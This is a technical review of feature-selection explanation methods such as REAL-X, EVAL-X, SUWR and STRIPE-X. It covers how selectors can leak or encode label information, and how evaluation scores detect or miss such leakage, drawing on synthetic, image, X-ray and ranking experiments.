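To see why, suppose formula B applies, its four features give label 1 a probability of 90%, and the selector hides everything else, including x₁₁. An ideal EVAL-X then cannot determine which formula applies, so it averages B's 90% with the 50% that formula A gives on average when its features are hidden, and gets 70%. This is too low, but EVAL-X still predicts label 1, so its accuracy does not change. AUROC is slightly more sensitive to the difference, and a score based on the probabilities themselves would be more sensitive still.

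A drop in AUROC from a method's own predictor to EVAL-X is a better warning sign than EVAL-X accuracy alone. On S1, INVASE's AUROC fell from 0.803 to 0.740, while REAL-X's fell only from 0.782 to 0.774. Someone who had only the EVAL-X accuracies would have little reason to suspect that a feature relevant to every example was usually missing from the selection.

### Digits and chest X-rays

For each method on MNIST, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that showed the fewest pixels while staying within 5% of the accuracy on complete images. L2X used its one-pixel code. BASE-X encoded some digits, such as 1 and 7, by showing very few pixels or none. INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which they attributed to poor optimisation with so many features. REAL-X selected pixels along the strokes or in regions that distinguish between digits.

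The other image test concerned cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Doctors can diagnose it by comparing the width of the heart with the width of the chest and examining the heart's outline, so a good explanation should show those edges. The researchers took 5,600 X-rays from a public collection, about half with cardiomegaly, and used 5,000 for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing. The selectors chose square blocks of the image instead of single pixels.

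Two expert radiologists then looked at 50 random test images. For each image, they saw the four methods' selections in random order and ranked them by whether each gave enough information to diagnose cardiomegaly. Ties were allowed, and 1 is the best rank.

| Method | MNIST, own predictor | MNIST, EVAL-X | X-rays, own predictor | X-rays, EVAL-X | Radiologists' average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
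| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 75.0% | 70.3% | 1.08 |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 3.57 |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% | 2.85 |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 74.3% | 51.7% | 2.29 |

A model trained on complete X-rays was right 78.0% of the time, so all four methods seemed to lose little accuracy by hiding most of the image. With EVAL-X, however, the three jointly trained methods did hardly better than guessing. On 300 images, a score of 54% is not reliably different from 50%. Jethani and colleagues report an EVAL-X AUROC of 0.777 for REAL-X and at most 0.595 for the others.

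On these images, a method's own predictor can outperform EVAL-X because the masks leak information, or because EVAL-X trained with half of the features visible and may do badly on very sparse masks, even those that leak nothing. L2X's masks are clearly leaking, because the value of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits with 96% accuracy. For INVASE and BASE-X, the paper gives the penalty but not the number of visible pixels, so it is hard to tell how much of the 36 to 43 point drop on MNIST comes from leakage.

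REAL-X also lost 7 points on MNIST, although its own predictor and EVAL-X are trained with the same loss and the same kind of masks. If both had learned the true probabilities, they would have scored the same. REAL-X's selector had probably found masks on which its own predictor's errors happened to help, and EVAL-X, which was trained separately, did not share all of those errors. On the X-rays the drop was 4.7 points, or 14 images out of 300, which could be partly chance.

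The shared loss also gives REAL-X an advantage in the comparison, because its selector is trained with a predictor almost identical to the one that scores it, while the other selectors are not. Scoring with the 2,048 separate models, which share no network, increased REAL-X's lead over BASE-X on S1 from 0.012 to 0.025, so the lead there does not come from the particular errors of EVAL-X. But the separate models estimate the same probabilities as EVAL-X, so a selector that steers would score well with either.

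The radiologists ranked the methods using medical knowledge, so their judgement does not depend on a predictor trained with random masks. They gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08, which means they almost always put it first or tied for first. They also preferred BASE-X to INVASE and L2X, a difference that EVAL-X accuracy had not shown.

The radiologists' rankings show only that REAL-X's selections were more useful than three sets of poor ones, not that they were enough for a doctor to make a diagnosis. The two radiologists did not try to diagnose the patients from the visible blocks, and the paper does not report how often they agreed with each other. The methods may also have shown different amounts of the image, which would favour whichever showed the most. A stricter test would have every method show the same number of blocks and ask the radiologists for a diagnosis.

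### Selecting regions instead of pixels

Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025) argue in *From Pixels to Perception* that hiding individual pixels is a poor way to explain an image classifier, because a picture with most of its pixels missing can still be easy to recognise. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier that saw only an evenly spaced grid of 20% of each image's pixels reached 94.6% accuracy, compared with 95.8% on complete images. The grid is the same for every image, so it explains nothing, yet it would count as a short and accurate explanation.

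Their method, P2P, first uses a standard algorithm to divide each image into about 100 patches that follow its visible edges. The selector gives each patch a probability of being visible, taking into account which patches belong together, and then draws a hard mask. A penalty applies only when the expected visible area exceeds a limit, which varies at random between 5% and 100% of the image during training. In use, P2P starts with a low limit and raises it until the classifier reaches a chosen confidence level, so difficult images have larger visible areas.

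P2P has no specific protection against leakage. It trains the selector and classifier together on one loss, and the classifier learns only from the selector's masks. Vandenhirtz and Vogt mention that REAL-X uses random masks to prevent a code, but they do not use such masks themselves or run a test like EVAL-X. Restricting the selector to regions does not prevent a code either. With 100 patches, 101 masks show at most one patch, which is enough to encode ten classes, and 5,051 masks show at most two, which is enough to encode the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

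P2P was compared with REAL-X and other methods on six datasets, with the visible area matched and results averaged over ten runs. On four of them, localisation was also measured, meaning the share of the visible area that falls on the object or scene to be recognised.

| Dataset | Visible area | Accuracy, evenly spaced pixels | Accuracy, REAL-X | Accuracy, P2P | Localisation, random mask | Localisation, REAL-X | Localisation, P2P |
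|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 94.6% | 90.4% | 94.5% | – | – | – |
| COCO-10 | 40% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 89.5% | 25.5% | 33.3% | 47.0% |
| ImageNet | 50% | 70.7% | 69.1% | 68.7% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet-9 | 30% | 93.9% | 89.3% | 94.4% | 38.5% | 56.1% | 69.3% |
| BAM, object | 20% | 87.6% | 82.6% | 88.9% | 22.9% | 71.2% | 83.0% |
| BAM, scene | 20% | 92.2% | 85.5% | 91.9% | 77.1% | 95.2% | 98.2% |

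P2P was more accurate than REAL-X on every dataset except ImageNet, and more of its visible area fell on the target. REAL-X was less accurate than the evenly spaced grid on all six datasets.

Vandenhirtz and Vogt suggest that REAL-X falls behind because its classifier was trained on random masks and then frozen, so it cannot adapt to the more structured masks that the selector produces. The grid's classifier was trained on the same mask used at test time. The accuracies therefore compare ways of training a classifier as much as ways of selecting features.

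P2P's classifier can adapt to its selector, which may improve accuracy legitimately or by letting the mask leak the label. Two results suggest that P2P did not rely on masks that fully encode the label. First, it needed between 20% and 48% of the image on average to reach the required confidence, while a mask that fully encoded the label would have needed only a patch or two. Second, BAM images consist of an object pasted onto an unrelated scene, so nothing outside the target helps to predict the label. When the label was the object, 83.0% of the visible area fell on it, compared with 22.9% for a random mask. P2P's masks could still have leaked some information about the label while showing mostly relevant regions, as INVASE's did on the synthetic data.

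Vandenhirtz and Vogt also found that P2P's classifier quickly recovers its original prediction as the most important pixels appear one after another on a black image. They take this as evidence that the explanations are faithful. But this classifier was trained with the selector, so it would also recover its prediction quickly if it were using information hidden in the mask.

One of their smaller comparisons favours REAL-X. InfoMask, an earlier method that learns masks over individual pixels, reached 94.7% accuracy on ImageNet-9, but its localisation was 38.6%, the same as a random mask. REAL-X, which also selects individual pixels, was five points less accurate, but its localisation was 56.1%, so its pixels were much more likely to be on the object.

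Vandenhirtz and Vogt tested REAL-X only on pixels, but random-mask training can also be used with regions, and the X-ray study had already combined REAL-X with blocks. Running REAL-X on P2P's regions and scoring both methods with an EVAL-X trained on random sets of regions would show how much of P2P's advantage comes from the regions and how much comes from letting the classifier adapt to the selector.

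## A ten-feature problem that shows what random masks leave open

Random-mask training keeps the predictor from learning a code, but it doesn't limit what information the selector can use to pick features. In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) determined which selectors reveal no hidden information through their choices, and calculated the best result such a selector can achieve on a small problem. Four existing methods, including REAL-X, did better than this limit, so all four leak by their definition.

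### Label leakage and feature leakage

Let x_S stand for the visible values and x_H for the hidden ones. A selector has no label leakage if

P(y | x_S, m) = P(y | x_S)

for every label and every mask it can produce. The steering selector in the coin game fails this test. A selector has no feature leakage if the same holds for the hidden values:

P(x_H | x_S, m) = P(x_H | x_S)

In the paper's example, the label is the sum of two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.

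| x₁ | x₂ | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x₁ = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x₂ = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | x₂ = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Each masked input corresponds to only one pair of feature values, so a predictor trained with this selector can recover both features and the label, even though the selector shows only 0.75 features on average. Seeing x₂ = 1 without knowledge of the selector would leave the label equally likely to be 1 or 2.

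Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector is free of both kinds of leakage if and only if it gives each mask the same probability for any two inputs that agree on the features the mask shows. The selector in the table breaks this rule because it shows x₂ alone for the input (0, 1) but never for (1, 1), even though both have x₂ = 1. One such pair is enough to prove leakage, but ruling it out requires checking every pair.

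The proof applies Bayes' rule in the same way as the argument for random masks. Random masks meet the condition because their probabilities don't depend on any values. Most trained selectors don't meet it, since they compute each feature's score from the whole input. Even dividing each score by the total, the usual way to make probabilities add up to 1, can violate the condition, because the total depends on hidden values.

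### The lowest error without leakage

The test problem has ten features, each 0 or 1, and all 1,024 combinations are equally likely. The label is

y = (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈ + x₉x₁₀)²

A pair adds to the sum only if both of its features are 1. If x₁ is 0, the value of x₂ makes no difference, so the features that matter vary from input to input.

Because everything about this problem is known, Oosterhuis and colleagues could find the best leak-free selectors by linear programming, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities of the masks. Under the leak-free condition, a mask must have the same probability for all inputs that share its visible values. Each of the ten features can be 0, 1 or hidden, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 unknowns. For each input, the probabilities of its masks must add up to 1. The predictor is a table of the average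 label for each set of visible values. The program minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty per visible feature, and different penalties give the lowest possible error for different numbers of features.

The researchers then trained L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, a network for tabular data that selects features in several steps. They trained and scored each method on all 1,024 inputs, the same information the linear program had. All four had errors below the leak-free limit, and TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features.

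TabNet selected fewer features than the 7.5 that a leak-free selector needs on average to predict perfectly. Such a selector has to determine the outcome of every pair. It looks at one feature and, in the half of cases where that feature is 1, also needs the other, which averages 1.5 features per pair. A selector that encodes the label in its choice of mask needs far fewer, because the label has only six possible values and 11 masks show at most one feature. If it hides everything for the most common label and shows a different single feature for each of the others, it needs only 0.6 features on average.

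### Reading the mask or steering

REAL-X trains its predictor on random masks, so that predictor should not be able to use such a code. Whether the results of this test relied on one depends on which predictor produced them. According to the appendix, Oosterhuis and colleagues changed REAL-X's loss to squared error and otherwise kept the same network design as for L2X. They don't mention training a new predictor on the selector's masks, so they most likely scored REAL-X with its own predictor.

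That predictor trained on up to about two million randomly masked inputs (2,000 passes through 1,024 inputs), an average of 35 for each of the 59,049 possible masked inputs. That was enough data for it to come close to the true averages. If it did, REAL-X beat the limit by steering, as in the three-coin game.

Steering can easily beat the limit here. Suppose the predictor always gives the exact average label for the visible values, and a selector that knows all ten features shows two of them:

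- If the label is 0 or 1, it shows zeros from two different pairs, and the predictor answers 1.125.
- If the label is 4, it shows ones from two different pairs, and the predictor answers 4.125.
- If the label is 9 or more, it shows a pair in which both features are 1, and the predictor answers 4.75.

The steering selector's mean squared error is 4.15. A selector that reads one feature and uses its value to choose the second cannot achieve an error below 7.96. Both use the same predictor, so the whole difference comes from the steering selector's access to the eight features it hides.

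Two details leave some doubt about REAL-X. It normally replaces hidden features with zero, which is also a real value in this problem. If the experiment used that setting, the selector could hide a 0 without changing the predictor's input, and so avoid the penalty for showing it. The selector may also have exploited small errors in the predictor. Scoring REAL-X's selections with the linear program's table of averages would be a good check, because the table takes no information from the mask itself. If the selections still beat the limit, the selector must be using hidden values to choose them. No such test seems to have been published.

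### Does REAL-X leak?

Two years later, Ellinson and colleagues listed REAL-X as a method that avoids information leakage, but they did not cite the ten-feature test. By leakage they meant that the predictor exploits the pattern of hidden features. REAL-X passed their check for this, which counted how often each method showed the control-flow feature.

The disagreement is mostly about definitions. Ellinson and colleagues are concerned with what the predictor learns, while the leak-free condition applies only to the selector, so no way of training the predictor can satisfy it. A selector that receives the whole input, as in REAL-X and Ellinson and colleagues' own method, Hide&Seek, violates the condition unless its choices happen to ignore the hidden values.

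Oosterhuis and colleagues describe REAL-X as adding noise to the selector's masks. This understates what the method does, because the predictor never trains on those masks. REAL-X prevents the predictor from learning a code, but its selector can still leak information.

The strict definition also rules out some explanations that seem good. Suppose a selector with access to all ten features shows one zero from every pair that has one, and both features of every other pair. It shows 6.25 features on average, fewer than the leak-free minimum of 7.5 for perfect prediction. The visible values determine the label, so the choice of features can't reveal anything more about it. There is therefore no label leakage, but there is feature leakage. If x₂ = 0 is visible and x₁ is hidden, x₁ is more likely to be 1, because if both were 0 the selector might have shown x₁ instead.

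| Selector in the ten-feature problem | Average number visible | Mean squared error | Label leakage | Feature leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different mask for each label | 0.6 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Steering with two features | 2 | 4.15 | Yes | Yes |
| One zero per pair, or both ones | 6.25 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Best two-step choice without hidden values | 2 | 7.96 | No | No |
| Leak-free, settling every pair | 7.5 | 0 | No | No |

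The selector in the third row finds the smallest sufficient set that Ellinson and colleagues are looking for. Oosterhuis and colleagues would reject this selector. It is a counterexample to their argument that feature leakage implies label leakage whenever features and labels are correlated.

A selector that beats the leak-free limit must therefore have used hidden values, but its explanations don't necessarily mislead about the label. TabNet's result proves label leakage, because two visible features can never determine all five pairs. The evidence for label leakage in REAL-X comes more from its training, which rewards steering.

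### Choosing features without looking at the rest

To guarantee that a selector doesn't leak, Oosterhuis and colleagues propose sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR). It selects features in steps:

1. Start with every feature hidden.
2. Give the selector only the features that are visible so far. It returns a probability of stopping and a probability for each possible next choice.
3. Decide at random, using the first probability, whether to stop. If not, draw one or more new features and make them visible.
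4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the selector stops or reaches a maximum number of steps. Features that have become visible stay visible.
5. Give the visible features to the predictor.

SUWR's first choice depends on no feature values, and each later choice depends only on values already revealed. Revealed values stay visible, so every value that influenced a choice is still visible at the end. This proves that the probability of the final mask depends only on visible values, as the condition requires. If SUWR could hide a feature again after revealing it, the final mask might depend on that feature's hidden value.

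The guarantee comes from what information the selector has when it makes its choices, so it holds with any training method. The selector and predictor can even be trained together on the selector's own masks, as in dynamic feature selection. In the paper's version, training runs through all the steps for each example, calculates the loss after each step, and weights it by the probability that SUWR would have stopped there. Ordinary gradient descent trains the stopping probabilities, and reinforcement learning trains the choice of features.

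To avoid leaking information, SUWR has to choose its first feature without seeing any of the input. It can learn which feature is best to start with, but the probabilities for the first choice are the same for every input. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that no leak-free selector can avoid this if it may show only one feature and every combination of feature values can occur. In the coin game, a leak-free selector that shows one coin can't adapt its choice to the coins, so its predictor is right at most 75% of the time.

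They conjecture that SUWR can reproduce every leak-free selector when all combinations of values are possible, but could not complete a proof. SUWR can't always do this when some combinations never occur. Suppose exactly one of three features is 1 in every input. A selector can show just that feature without leaking anything, because a visible 1 implies that the other two are 0. SUWR would have to pick features before seeing their values, and any 0 it revealed before finding the 1 would stay visible.

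### Results on synthetic data

In the ten-feature test, SUWR came close to the leak-free limit without crossing it. Oosterhuis and colleagues also ran SUWR on the synthetic datasets used to test REAL-X, in which x₁₁ is the control-flow feature. The results are averages over five runs. Cells with two numbers give results for S1 and S2, and a third number is for S3.

| Method | How often x₁₁ was selected (%) | Relevant features that were selected (%) | Selected features that were irrelevant, S1 (%) | AUROC |
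|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUWR | 100, 100 | 98.0, 99.6, 97.4 | 20.0 | 0.810, 0.816, 0.896 |
| REAL-X | 100, 100 | 99.9, 99.8, 97.2 | 41.9 | 0.748, 0.774, 0.842 |
| INVASE | 56.0, 40.7 | 91.0, 76.0, 89.4 | 10.2 | 0.792, 0.780, 0.877 |
| TabNet | 99.7, 98.9 | 91.5, 92.5, 97.5 | 29.5 | 0.789, 0.791, 0.870 |
| L2X | 56.5, 51.0 | 79.2, 71.9, 80.1 | 34.7 | 0.781, 0.788, 0.876 |
| Correct features given | 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 0.818, 0.823, 0.902 |

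SUWR's predictions were the most accurate, and nearly as good as those of a predictor that received exactly the correct features. It also learned to start by revealing x₁₁, which determines what to look at next. But REAL-X was just as good at finding x₁₁ and slightly better at finding the other relevant features on S1 and S2. INVASE selected fewer irrelevant features than SUWR on both datasets, but it often left out x₁₁. On a simpler dataset that always uses formula B, INVASE selected exactly the right features, while SUWR found 97% of the relevant ones.

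SUWR's large advantage over REAL-X in avoiding irrelevant features may come from tuning. On S1, 41.9% of the features REAL-X selected in the 2024 experiment were irrelevant, compared with 10.7% in the original 2021 experiment and 15% in the 2026 rerun, both lower than SUWR's 20.0%. For S1 and S2, the 2024 experiment used the lowest of the four penalties tried for REAL-X, which does little to discourage selecting extra features. SUWR could also select at most five features, one per step, and no example has more than five relevant features. REAL-X and INVASE had no such limit.

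Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that SUWR predicts better because selectors that leak information have more ways to overfit. This is plausible for L2X and INVASE, which can learn a code that works on the training examples but fails on new ones. REAL-X's lower accuracy could instead come from its predictor, which must handle every possible mask, and from the many irrelevant features it received.

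### Digits and clothes

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the researchers compared SUWR with REAL-X and with the concrete autoencoder (CAE), which selects the same features for every image. Each method had to tell all ten classes apart. It could select single pixels from the digits and 3-by-3 pixel blocks from the clothes.

SUWR was more accurate than both alternatives with the same number of features. On the clothes, it did better with six blocks than CAE did with ten. On the digits, its advantage over CAE became small beyond 30 pixels, so adapting the selection to each image helped little once that many pixels were visible. The blind first choice probably does little harm on such images, because the digits and clothes are always in roughly the same place.

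REAL-X did worse than CAE on both datasets. Oosterhuis and colleagues speculate that it overfitted because of leakage and that random masks made it harder to train. The second explanation seems more likely, because steering should raise the accuracy of REAL-X's own predictor, while training with half of the image visible prepares that predictor poorly for seeing only a few pixels or blocks.

The order of SUWR's selections can be informative. In one example, three blocks narrowed a digit down to a 3 or an 8. The fourth block was blank, and the prediction became 3. When the researchers filled that block with grey, the prediction changed to 8. A single picture highlighting all the selected blocks would not have shown which one decided between the two digits.

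### More features and other data

SUWR runs its selector once per step, which becomes slow if it reveals hundreds of features one at a time. Selecting blocks helps, and so would revealing several features per step, but larger steps give the selector fewer chances to adapt its choices to the features already revealed.

The follow-up work so far comes mostly from Delft University of Technology, where two of the three researchers worked. *Interpretability in Neural Information Retrieval* (Lyu, 2025), a doctoral thesis, includes the SUWR research and argues that the method also suits search engines. *Sequential Feature Selection for Neural Ranking Models in Learning-to-Rank* (He, 2025), a master's thesis, tests this on three collections of search queries. Each document comes with numerical features, such as how often the search terms appear in it, and the model has to rank the most relevant documents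 first. The score, NDCG@10, measures the quality of the first ten results, and 1 is perfect.

| Collection | Features available | Features SUWR used | Score with all features | SUWR | TabNet | LassoNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ2008 | 46 | 7 | 0.757 | 0.719 | 0.734 | 0.732 |
| Web10K | 136 | 10 | 0.491 | 0.399 | 0.485 | 0.382 |
| Yahoo! | 700 | 10 | 0.726 | 0.718 | 0.773 | 0.721 |

SUWR lost little on Yahoo! despite using only 10 of 700 features, but it lost a lot on Web10K. TabNet beat it on all three collections with about the same number of features. He notes that TabNet's score may benefit from leakage. TabNet can use all 700 features to select its eight or so, so the comparison doesn't measure how useful those eight are by themselves. TabNet also has a different architecture, which could explain part of its lead. When SUWR and L2X were limited to the same number of features,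 SUWR was slightly ahead on MQ2008, clearly ahead on Web10K and slightly behind on Yahoo!.

He also found that SUWR often chose the same features for different queries, which he considers a sign that its explanations are trustworthy. On MQ2008, for example, it used the similarity between the query and the document's text for 78% of queries, compared with 54% for L2X. Some of this consistency is built in, because SUWR has to make its first choice the same way every time.

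### When the strict condition is useful

The leak-free condition suits systems that make decisions from a few features, such as a doctor who orders one test at a time. The doctor can order a heart scan because of an abnormal troponin result, but the explanation must then include that result. It shows everything that influenced the decision, including tests that turned out to be uninformative.

SUWR is less suited to explaining a model that has already read the whole input. Suppose a classifier labels a film review negative because its fortieth word is "terrible". A good explanation would select just that word. SUWR can select it only if the words already revealed happen to lead there, and those words would have to stay visible too. Its explanation would show how a predictor could reach the same answer by reading a few words in sequence, which may be quite different from how the classifier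 reached it. Neither He nor Oosterhuis and colleagues tested SUWR on running text.

Forbidding label leakage may be enough for such models. The selector could then search the whole input for decisive evidence, as long as the visible features justify the prediction by themselves. In the ten-feature problem, this rule would let a selector go straight to a zero in each pair but would still rule out steering. He lists the lack of user studies as a limitation of the ranking experiments, and the original paper has none either. It is therefore unknown whether people would notice or mind the feature leakage that this looser rule allows.

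## Selections that depend on hidden features, and scores meant to detect them

SUWR avoids leakage by limiting what the selector sees. Most selectors read the whole input, so their users need a way to check the selections afterwards. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines the leak such a check should find, proves that three existing scores can miss it, and proposes a new score, STRIPE-X. Puli had earlier led the work on reweighting images with misleading backgrounds, and Ranganath had helped create REAL-X and EVAL-X, which the new paper criticises.

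### What counts as encoding

Suppose a selector shows a set of features S with values x_S. The selection encodes if the label still depends on the fact that the selector chose S, even once we know x_S. To write this down, let E be 1 if the selector chooses S for an input and 0 if it chooses anything else. A selector encodes if, for some set and values that it really shows,

P(y | x_S, E = 1) ≠ P(y | x_S, E = 0)

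This can happen only if the visible values leave some doubt about whether the selector would choose S, and if the choice is informative about the label. A selector that picks between two features according to a third, purely random one meets only the first condition. Its choice depends on a hidden value, but that value is unrelated to the label, so the choice doesn't mislead anyone.

Oosterhuis and colleagues call this condition label leakage; Puli and colleagues reached it without citing them. The condition does not cover feature leakage. If a selector doesn't encode, knowing how it works doesn't change the probability of the label given the visible values, so readers can interpret those values without considering how they were selected.

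Puli and colleagues sort the known examples into three kinds:

- Encoding by position: the location of the visible feature gives away the label and its value is useless, as with the pixels that stood for dogs and cats in Jethani's example. A predictor has to read the mask to benefit.
- Encoding by prediction: the selector works out the label from the whole input, then shows the feature that points most strongly to that label by itself. The steering selector in the coin game does this when it shows a coin that agrees with the majority.
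- Encoding by control flow: an image contains a coloured patch and two animal photographs, and the colour determines which photograph sets the label. The selector shows the right photograph and hides the colour.

Attention weights can encode by control flow even in a model that predicts as well as possible. Puli and colleagues construct a small attention model with three inputs, where the sign of the third determines which of the other two affects the label. As its attention becomes sharper, the model approaches the correct label probabilities. It uses the third input to compute the attention weights but puts the most weight on whichever of the other two affects the label, so someone who reads only the most highlighted input doesn't see the third input, which determined the selection.

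### Three coins and a hidden switch

Their main example uses three fair coins, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. If c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9 and 1 − a with probability 0.1. If c = 0, it depends on b in the same way. The selector shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, and never shows c.

Suppose we see that a = 1. If we don't know how the selector works, the chance that the label is 1 is 70%, halfway between 90% when c = 1 and 50% when c = 0. But this selector shows a only when c = 1, so the chance is really 90%, which means the selection encodes information about the label beyond what the value of a provides.

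Neither of Bai and colleagues' remedies helps here. The label is 1 with probability 1/2 whichever coin is visible, so P(y|m) equals P(y) and every instance weight is 1. Weighted training is therefore the same as ordinary training, and the predictor learns to assign 90% probability to the visible coin's value.

A random-mask predictor correctly gives the visible coin 70%. The label matches the coin that the encoding selector shows 90% of the time, so the average log-likelihood, in natural logarithms, is

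0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 = −0.44

If the selector always shows a, the label matches it only 70% of the time, and the average is

0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61

Scores closer to zero are better, so a selector limited to one feature improves its score by encoding. Puli and colleagues prove that no selector limited to one coin can score above −0.44 with this predictor.

| What the selector shows | Score, predictor trained on its masks | Score, random-mask predictor | Encodes |
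|---|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a and b it points to | −0.33 | −0.33 | No |
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | −0.33 | −0.44 | Yes |
| Always a | −0.61 | −0.61 | No |
| Always c | −0.69 | −0.69 | No |

The random-mask predictor does help, because it rewards the selector for also showing c when the budget allows. Showing c as well raises the score by 0.12, so if a penalty λ per feature replaces the fixed budget, the selector will show c when λ is below 0.12. When λ is between 0.12 and 0.25, the encoding selection is best, and above 0.25 it is best to show nothing.

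This probably explains why REAL-X always selected the control-flow feature in the synthetic tests of 2021 and 2026. Its penalties were low enough that selecting the feature was worthwhile. Raising the penalty to get shorter explanations could make the same method hide the feature.

### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues call a score a weak detector if it never gives its best possible value to a selection that encodes, and a strong detector if it ranks every selection that doesn't encode above every selection that does. Weak detection is enough to recognise a perfect explanation. But most explanations are imperfect, and when one imperfect explanation scores higher than another, a weak detector doesn't show whether encoding is the reason.

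ROAR is not even a weak detector. As Hooker and colleagues define it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), ROAR removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, trains a new model on what is left, and treats a drop in accuracy as a sign of a good ranking. (The objection by Jethani and colleagues, that a retrained model can learn the code, applies to the opposite procedure, in which the new model sees only the selected features.)

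In the example with the switch, removing the encoding selector's choice leaves b and c when c = 1, and a and c when c = 0. The remaining coins carry no information about the label, so the new model can only guess. ROAR gives the encoding selection a perfect score, although that selection never includes c, which matters every time. Puli and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two extra noise coins. The retrained model's log-likelihood was about −0.69, the value for guessing, for both the encoding selection and an explanation that selected everything.

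ROAR remains in use, and it has other problems. A version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) prepared for a 2026 workshop lists more than a dozen papers that relied on ROAR, the latest from 2025. It also reports that ROAR persistently favours blurry explanations.

FRESH also fails, though the proof in the 2024 paper concerns an unusual version of it. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) introduced FRESH, which builds text classifiers in three steps. A model trained on full texts gives each word an importance score, an extractor uses the scores to produce a short snippet, and a separate classifier learns to predict the label from snippets alone. Jain and colleagues call the snippet faithful by construction because it is the final classifier's only input.

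Used as a score, FRESH measures how well a new classifier predicts the label from the selected text. Puli and colleagues instead treat it as a test of how well the *unselected* features predict the label, which makes it fail for the same reason as ROAR. The original version would also fail on their example. A classifier that receives only the visible coin's value, without knowing which coin it is, learns that the label matches it 90% of the time, which is as accurate as any classifier can be with all three coins. Jain and colleagues' guarantee holds for the classifier, but it doesn't cover why the snippet was chosen, which can depend on words that the snippet leaves out.

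### Why EVAL-X is a weak detector only

EVAL-X does better because it scores selections with a random-mask predictor. A selection can get the best possible score, which is the full input's score, only if P(y | x_S) = P(y | x) for practically every input. In that case, learning which set the selector chose can't change the label probabilities, because the full input determines the choice, so the selection can't encode.

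This guarantee does not hold below the best score. In the simulation, the selection that encodes by control flow scored about −0.4 and the one that always shows the first coin about −0.6, in line with the hand calculation.

Even weak detection requires a score based on probabilities. Accuracy and AUROC can both miss a hidden control-flow feature, as accuracy did on the synthetic data used to test REAL-X. In the switch example, EVAL-X predicts the visible coin's value and is right 90% of the time, as it would be if it also received c. In simulations by Puli and colleagues, several encoding selections matched the best explanation on accuracy and AUROC.

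These distinctions help with interpreting a film-review test by Hsia and colleagues. EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy on ten words chosen only to fit the predicted label, against the classifier's 92.5% on complete reviews. Jethani and colleagues had suggested looking for a sharp fall in accuracy, and Hsia and colleagues set the threshold at a 10% drop, so the ten-word selection narrowly passed. Accuracy had a spread of 5.4 points across five versions of EVAL-X, and a five-word selection would have failed.

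They also tried exploiting EVAL-X. A selector that can query the evaluator only needs to find one word in the review that makes EVAL-X output the desired label. Whenever such a word exists, EVAL-X agrees with the classifier. A selector without this access can train its own copies of EVAL-X on the same data and use their votes instead. With four copies, accuracy was 84.0% for one word, 80.0% for ten words and 91.0% for 100 words.

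These results are consistent with the proof of weak detection. The proof shows only that selections that encode can't get the best score, and most of the selections above scored below the full review. The proof also concerns log-likelihood, whereas Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy and AUROC, and it assumes that the evaluator gives the true probabilities. A selector that searches for words to which the evaluator gives too much weight is exploiting the evaluator's errors in estimating those probabilities.

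The longest selections may not encode much. Hsia and colleagues call an explanation encoded if its maker used only the predicted label, while Puli and colleagues look at what the choice of words reveals beyond the words themselves. A hundred strongly worded terms from one review may show its sentiment so clearly that knowing how the selector picked them adds little.

The practical complaint still holds despite this reply. Weak detection helps only if someone knows the best possible score and requires an explanation to reach it. People mostly use EVAL-X to compare short, imperfect explanations, and in those comparisons a selector can get a higher score by encoding.

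### Adding a penalty for encoding

STRIPE-X subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X log-likelihood:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · φ

Here α is a fixed number, and φ, which Puli and colleagues call the ENCODE-METER, measures how much the selection encodes. φ is the mutual information between the label and the selector's choice given the visible values, averaged over the selections that occur. It is zero if and only if the selector doesn't encode.

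In the switch example we can calculate φ exactly. Once we know a, the remaining uncertainty about the label is 0.611. If we also learn whether the selector chose a, the uncertainty is 0.325 when it did and 0.693 when it didn't, which averages 0.509. The difference between 0.611 and 0.509 is φ, or 0.102. With α = 20, the value used in all of the paper's experiments, the encoding selection's score falls from −0.44 to −2.48. The selections that don't encode keep their EVAL-X scores.

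A selection that doesn't encode can never have a worse STRIPE-X score than a predictor that uses only how common each label is, because genuine information about the label can't lower the score on average. For two equally common labels that minimum is −0.69, so an accurate STRIPE-X score below it proves that a selection encodes. Users can therefore test an explanation without having a better one to compare it with.

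For real data, φ has to be estimated:

1. Train an EVAL-X model to predict the label from subsets of the features.
2. Train a second model to predict, from the visible values, whether the selector chose this set. Give it the label in half of the cases and a blank in the other half.
3. For each selection, draw possible labels from the EVAL-X model and measure how much each one changes the second model's prediction.
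4. Average these changes to get φ.

If the selector doesn't encode, the label makes no difference to the second model. The second model is specific to one selector, so each new explanation method requires more training. Puli and colleagues also describe a version that replaces the second model with a generative model, which can fill in the hidden features so that the selector can be run again.

### Dogs, cats and REAL-X

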